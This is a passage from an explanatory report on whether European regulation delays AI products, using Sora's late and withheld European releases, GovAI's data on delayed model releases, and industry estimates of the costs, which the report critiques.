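| Original Sora on the web | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 13 March 2026 in the US, 26 April 2026 in Europe |
| Sora 2 app | 30 September 2025 | Never | 26 April 2026 |
| Sora 2 through OpenAI's API | 6 October 2025 | Probably the same day | 24 September 2026 |

Sora ran for 503 days, and European subscribers had access for 422 of them. They missed the first 81 days, or about 16% of the total. In February 2025, that had looked like a short wait for a product that might last for many years.

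Europeans missed all 208 days of the Sora 2 app. By that measure, its non-release was a greater loss than the first delay, but it is hard to say how much greater. Europeans could probably still use the model through Microsoft or a developer's product, while during the first delay most of them had no legitimate way to use Sora at all. The non-release was also harder to recognise at the time, because OpenAI never announced that it would keep the app out of Europe. As late as 23 March 2026, a European waiting for the app could reasonably have believed that it was only delayed.

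## Whether regulation slows access to AI products

Critics of European regulation cited Sora's 81-day delay as one example of a wider problem. Burke (2025), in *Innovation Gap*, listed it alongside delays to Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and AI products from Meta and Apple. The full argument has four steps:

1. AI products reach Europe later than the United States.
2. Regulation is the main cause.
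3. The delays do real harm.
4. The EU and Britain should therefore change their rules or the way they enforce them.

Someone could accept the first three and still reject the last, because a delay may be worthwhile if people get better protection in return.

### How often products arrive late

The best figures come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026.

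The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26) relative to the US. GovAI counts 68 cases in total, which is close to the sum of the two, so a release that was late in both places probably counts twice.

The 11% figure counts short delays and models that never arrived equally, and it gives a minor research model the same weight as a flagship. Meta also raises the average. It delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, so the combined rate for the other three companies must be below 11%.

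GovAI also checked whether Europeans had to wait for the best model available at the time, as ranked by the research group Epoch AI. Britain never had to wait, and the EU waited only once, for 71 days in 2024, when Anthropic held back the web version of Claude 3 Opus. European developers could still use the model through Anthropic's API on the same day as Americans.

Delays have generally become rarer, and from January to May 2026 the four companies didn't delay or withhold any public releases in the EU or UK. GovAI suggests that the companies may have built up their compliance teams and gained more reason to sell everywhere, and that regulators may have made the data protection rules clearer.

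Several models were restricted to selected organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable and Mythos. GovAI concluded that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier for Europeans than regulation. OpenAI also postponed the public release of GPT-5.6 for reasons unrelated to European law. The delay came while the US government sought early access, teiss reports.

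For language models, then, the claim that Europe gets AI late was much weaker by 2026 than a few years earlier. But many complaints are about consumer features built on the models, which can lag even when the model is available. *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, reached the EU nine months after the US and were available in only eight member states in April 2025. OpenAI's Sora 2 app never reached the EU. Nobody has counted delays to consumer features as systematically as GovAI counted models.

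### Whether regulation is the cause

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of its 68 cases, or 82%, mainly to regulation. It attributes nine to other causes, such as too little computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The other three cases are in neither group.

Data protection law appears to be the main legal barrier, especially where companies trained models on personal data. Image, audio and real-time video features seem to face more trouble than text features. This makes it slightly more likely that data protection law helped delay Sora, although OpenAI cited online safety and content moderation rules.

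GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act or any other law had caused delays. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the data, and regulators couldn't enforce them until August 2026. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports that the researchers thought enforcement might create barriers later. Early signs suggest companies are not holding models back until every document is ready. When enforcement began, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found many gaps in the training-data summaries the Act requires.

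Some coverage of the GovAI study went further than its findings. Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* attributed the whole 11% to data protection rules, but GovAI attributes some cases to non-legal causes.

A more basic weakness of GovAI's attributions is that they rely on public sources, including the companies' own statements. A company that is short of chips or has an unfinished product may prefer to blame regulators. But a company may also say nothing about a private request from a regulator, so some legal delays could be missing from the 56. A researcher would probably have classed Sora's delay as regulatory, for example, based only on Altman's post and the statements OpenAI gave MLex, without any document to confirm it. Still, GovAI would have to be wrong about 22 of the 56 cases before regulation explained only half of the total, so the overall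 finding is fairly robust.

#### Three delays with different explanations

The legal explanation is weakest for the delay of OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT. It reached the EU months before the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions took effect, and the law did not change in the few weeks between the British and EU releases. However, Taylor Wessing cites reports that OpenAI blamed the Act, and Oona Lagercrantz, writing for the think tank CEPA, thought it was unclear whether the Act allowed models that can recognise emotion in speech.

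Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA) for its delay of Apple Intelligence in the EU, and this explanation is easier to test. The DMA requires Apple to let rival products work with iPhones and iPads, which Apple argued would put users' privacy and security at risk. These requirements cover the operating systems of iPhones and iPads but not Macs, and CEPA reports that EU customers could use Apple Intelligence in English on a Mac while still waiting for it on their phones. The GDPR and the AI Act apply to Macs too, which suggests that the DMA was the reason for the delay.

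This doesn't mean the DMA prohibited the features. Taylor Wessing thought the link between Apple's concerns and the delay remained unclear. Apple brought the features to European iPhones in spring 2025, even though lawmakers had not amended the DMA. Apple had asked the European Commission to clarify how much access it must give other companies. It could have been waiting for an answer, or using the delay to get a more favourable one.

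Meta's case is the best documented because a regulator openly intervened. In May 2024, Meta told its European users that it would train AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts, going back to 2007, unless they objected. The privacy group noyb filed complaints with 11 national authorities on 6 June. *AI at Risk in the EU* (Arnal, 2025) reports that Meta paused the plan on 14 June at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). CEPA reports that the DPC said the plan violated the GDPR, but Arnal's more detailed account describes a request followed by months of consultation.

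The DPC's request concerned training data, and Meta itself decided which products to hold back as a result. It chose not to release in Europe a Llama model that could handle images and sound, citing the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation. Jackson reports that Meta's chatbots for WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram arrived in Europe 18 months after their American release.

In October 2024 Meta left Texas and Illinois, as well as the EU and UK, out of a test of facial recognition for verifying users' identities, Taylor Wessing notes. It was still talking to regulators in all of those places. This supports the claim that regulation can delay products, and shows that it can do so in the US as well as in Europe.

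Sora's delay offers no comparison as useful as Apple's Macs.

#### Uncertainty or political pressure

A law may delay a product's launch without forbidding the product. Bill Echikson, a senior fellow at CEPA's Digital Innovation Initiative, told Burke that companies were delaying launches because of "an inordinate amount of uncertainty", especially about fines. Fines under the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though the top rate applies only to banned practices. A company that can't tell whether it complies may reasonably wait even if it would probably win in court.

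Echikson added that companies might also be "making a political point about overregulation". Lagercrantz, who works at the same initiative, said many European policymakers believe this.

People who argue that OpenAI uses access as leverage usually cite Altman's remarks in May 2023. Perrigo (2023) reports in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* that Altman said in London, while lawmakers were still drafting the AI Act, that OpenAI would try to comply, but "if we can't, we'll cease operating". He worried that the draft might class models like GPT-4 as high-risk and impose extra safety requirements. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that the rules "cannot be bargained". Two days after his original remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave Europe, according to ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI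 regulations* (2023).

Altman's remark was conditional, and he also said the law was "not inherently flawed". But he made it while the text was still open to change and dropped it within days of the criticism, so some suspicion of his later warnings is reasonable. The remark is weaker evidence about Sora, because OpenAI eventually launched it without winning any change in the law.

Other companies lobbied more openly. In September 2024 Meta organised an open letter in which more than 50 companies, including Ericsson and Spotify, asked for consistent rules on using European data. OpenAI did not sign it. According to GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws*, Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, found the letter vague and pointed out that Meta was the only big AI company to sign.

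#### The law or its enforcement

Arnal, an economist at the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, argues that the problem is the number of authorities that interpret the GDPR, not the GDPR itself. The EU's 27 members each have one, Germany has another 16 for its states, and Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein bring the total to 46. When the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular in early 2025, for instance, Italy's regulator blocked it, while the French and Spanish regulators opened investigations.

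Her main evidence is that Britain handled Meta's training plan faster under nearly the same law. Meta paused in both places in June 2024. After discussions with Britain's regulator, Meta made it easier for users to object and gave them longer to do so. On 13 September, 91 days after pausing in the EU, it announced that it would go ahead in Britain. The European Data Protection Board's opinion came in December, 186 days after the pause. However, the British regulator never formally approved the plan, so Meta accepted some legal risk there.

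GovAI's figures partly support Arnal. The EU had more delays than Britain despite similar law, and GovAI also blames tougher enforcement and slower guidance. But Britain still had about 26 delays to the EU's 41, and it should have had hardly any if enforcement were the only cause. Some of Britain's delays may have happened because companies launch in the whole region at once, and others may come from the law itself. Sora fits Arnal's theory poorly, since British customers waited as long as everyone else in the region.

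### What the delays cost

The 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus probably did little economic damage, because companies could build the model into their products from the first day. The wait affected people who used Anthropic's website. Those who wanted the best chatbot available were worse off, but they could use competing ones in the meantime.

Industry makes much larger claims. Jackson describes a report in which Google blamed regulation for Europe's weakness in AI and noted that Europe filed just 2% of the world's AI patents in 2022 and that only 34% of EU businesses used cloud computing. Late AI products can't explain much of this weakness, because most of the delays critics complain about came after 2022.

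The most detailed attempt to measure the harm is a survey published in October 2025. The App Association, a trade group that opposes much of the EU's technology regulation, commissioned it from the polling firm TechnoMetrica. TechnoMetrica surveyed 557 small technology firms online for the European part, *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025). Of these firms, 46% reported minor delays in getting AI tools compared with other regions, and 14% reported significant ones. Half said delays had slowed their own product development.

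Nearly 60% of European firms that develop AI said regulation had delayed their products, as did 44% of those in the US, which has no comparable federal AI law (Jones, 2025, *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). The gap of about 15 percentage points is a better measure of what stricter European rules might add than the European figure alone, though it still depends on what owners and managers believe caused their delays.

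The App Association estimates that delays cost the average European firm $109,000 to $375,000 a year. This is almost certainly too high because of an error in how it calculates the savings that firms miss. The calculation starts with a typical firm's yearly operating costs of $1.75 million and adjusts them for a delay of three to twelve months. It then multiplies the result by four fractions:

- 85% of firms save money with AI.
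- 60% face delays.
- An assumed 50% of savings depend on the delayed models.
- Firms fail to recover an assumed 70% of the lost savings through workarounds.

The formula omits how much AI saves a firm, a median of 8.9% of costs in the survey, and therefore counts everything a firm spends as savings. Including this percentage reduces the missed savings from $78,000–$313,000 to $7,000–$28,000. Adding the association's separate estimate of lost revenue, $31,000–$62,000, gives a total of roughly $38,000–$90,000.

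Even this may be an overstatement. The revenue estimate takes the 29% of firms that said they had lost clients or revenue opportunities and applies that share to all firms, but the association describes it as a share of the firms affected by the slowdowns. Delays of three to twelve months are also longer than the 71 days for Claude 3 Opus or the 81 days for Sora.

In TechnoMetrica's results, 61% of the firms expected regulation to speed up adoption by creating clarity and trust, while 16% expected it to slow adoption. In response to another question, 59% said additional rules would strengthen innovation. The App Association's executive summary mentions neither result.

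The association emphasises that more than a third of European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply with EU rules. The changes most often involved data handling and safety checks, so some of those it counts against the rules may have protected customers.

### What Europeans got in return

Sébastien Pant, a spokesman for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that if companies can't guarantee their products are legal, "consumers are not missing out", because those products are not yet safe to sell, Jackson reports. Vera Jourová, who led the European Commission's work on the GDPR, told CEPA that products might arrive a month or two late, or even half a year, but that the EU wanted to be sure they would do good.

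The clearest gains have been in how companies use personal data. After the Irish DPC took X to court, the company agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train its Grok model. Meta's British users got a better way to object to the use of their data. Users could not easily have negotiated these changes on their own.

BEUC's argument works less well for Sora, since the European version apparently had no extra protections that customers could see.

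Regulators can also act after a launch. According to Heywood and Znaty, Ofcom began investigating X on 12 January 2026 after people used Grok to make sexualised images of others without consent, and Britain's data protection regulator followed on 3 February. The harm had happened by then, which is BEUC's best argument for checking products before launch. But regulators can sometimes get improvements without keeping a product off the market. Jameson's *Mind the gap* describes how the British data protection regulator announced commitments in October 2026 from the largest model developers, whose products were already on sale.

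### Proposals to change the rules

The critics want different things. The App Association's president, Morgan Reed, told Jones that Europe should pause without weakening privacy protections, and Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, called for a pause to the AI Act. Arnal would keep the GDPR's principles and give the European data protection board more staff and the power to make binding decisions. Markeviciute reports that John Lidiard, a GovAI researcher, asked only that policymakers consider delays when they design and implement rules.

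If GovAI is right about what caused past delays, Arnal's proposal would have done more to reduce them than pausing the AI Act. The proposal would not have helped with Sora if online safety law was the obstacle, and it would not apply in Britain.

The EU has begun to change its rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify its digital laws. The part on AI is now law as Regulation 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026, which amends the AI Act and EU rules on aviation and machinery, according to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) calls it the first major amendment to the Act. The regulation postponed the duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also banned AI "nudification" apps from 2 December 2026, which made the rules stricter for some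 image and video tools.

The part on data protection has moved more slowly, although GovAI's findings suggest it matters more for access. The European Commission's draft, proposed in November 2025, would confirm in the GDPR that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. The European Parliament was still considering the data rules in summer 2026, according to Markeviciute. The EU was also reviewing its copyright rules to protect authors. Markeviciute warned that the most advanced models could become harder to get in Europe if regulators apply the new copyright rules too rigidly.
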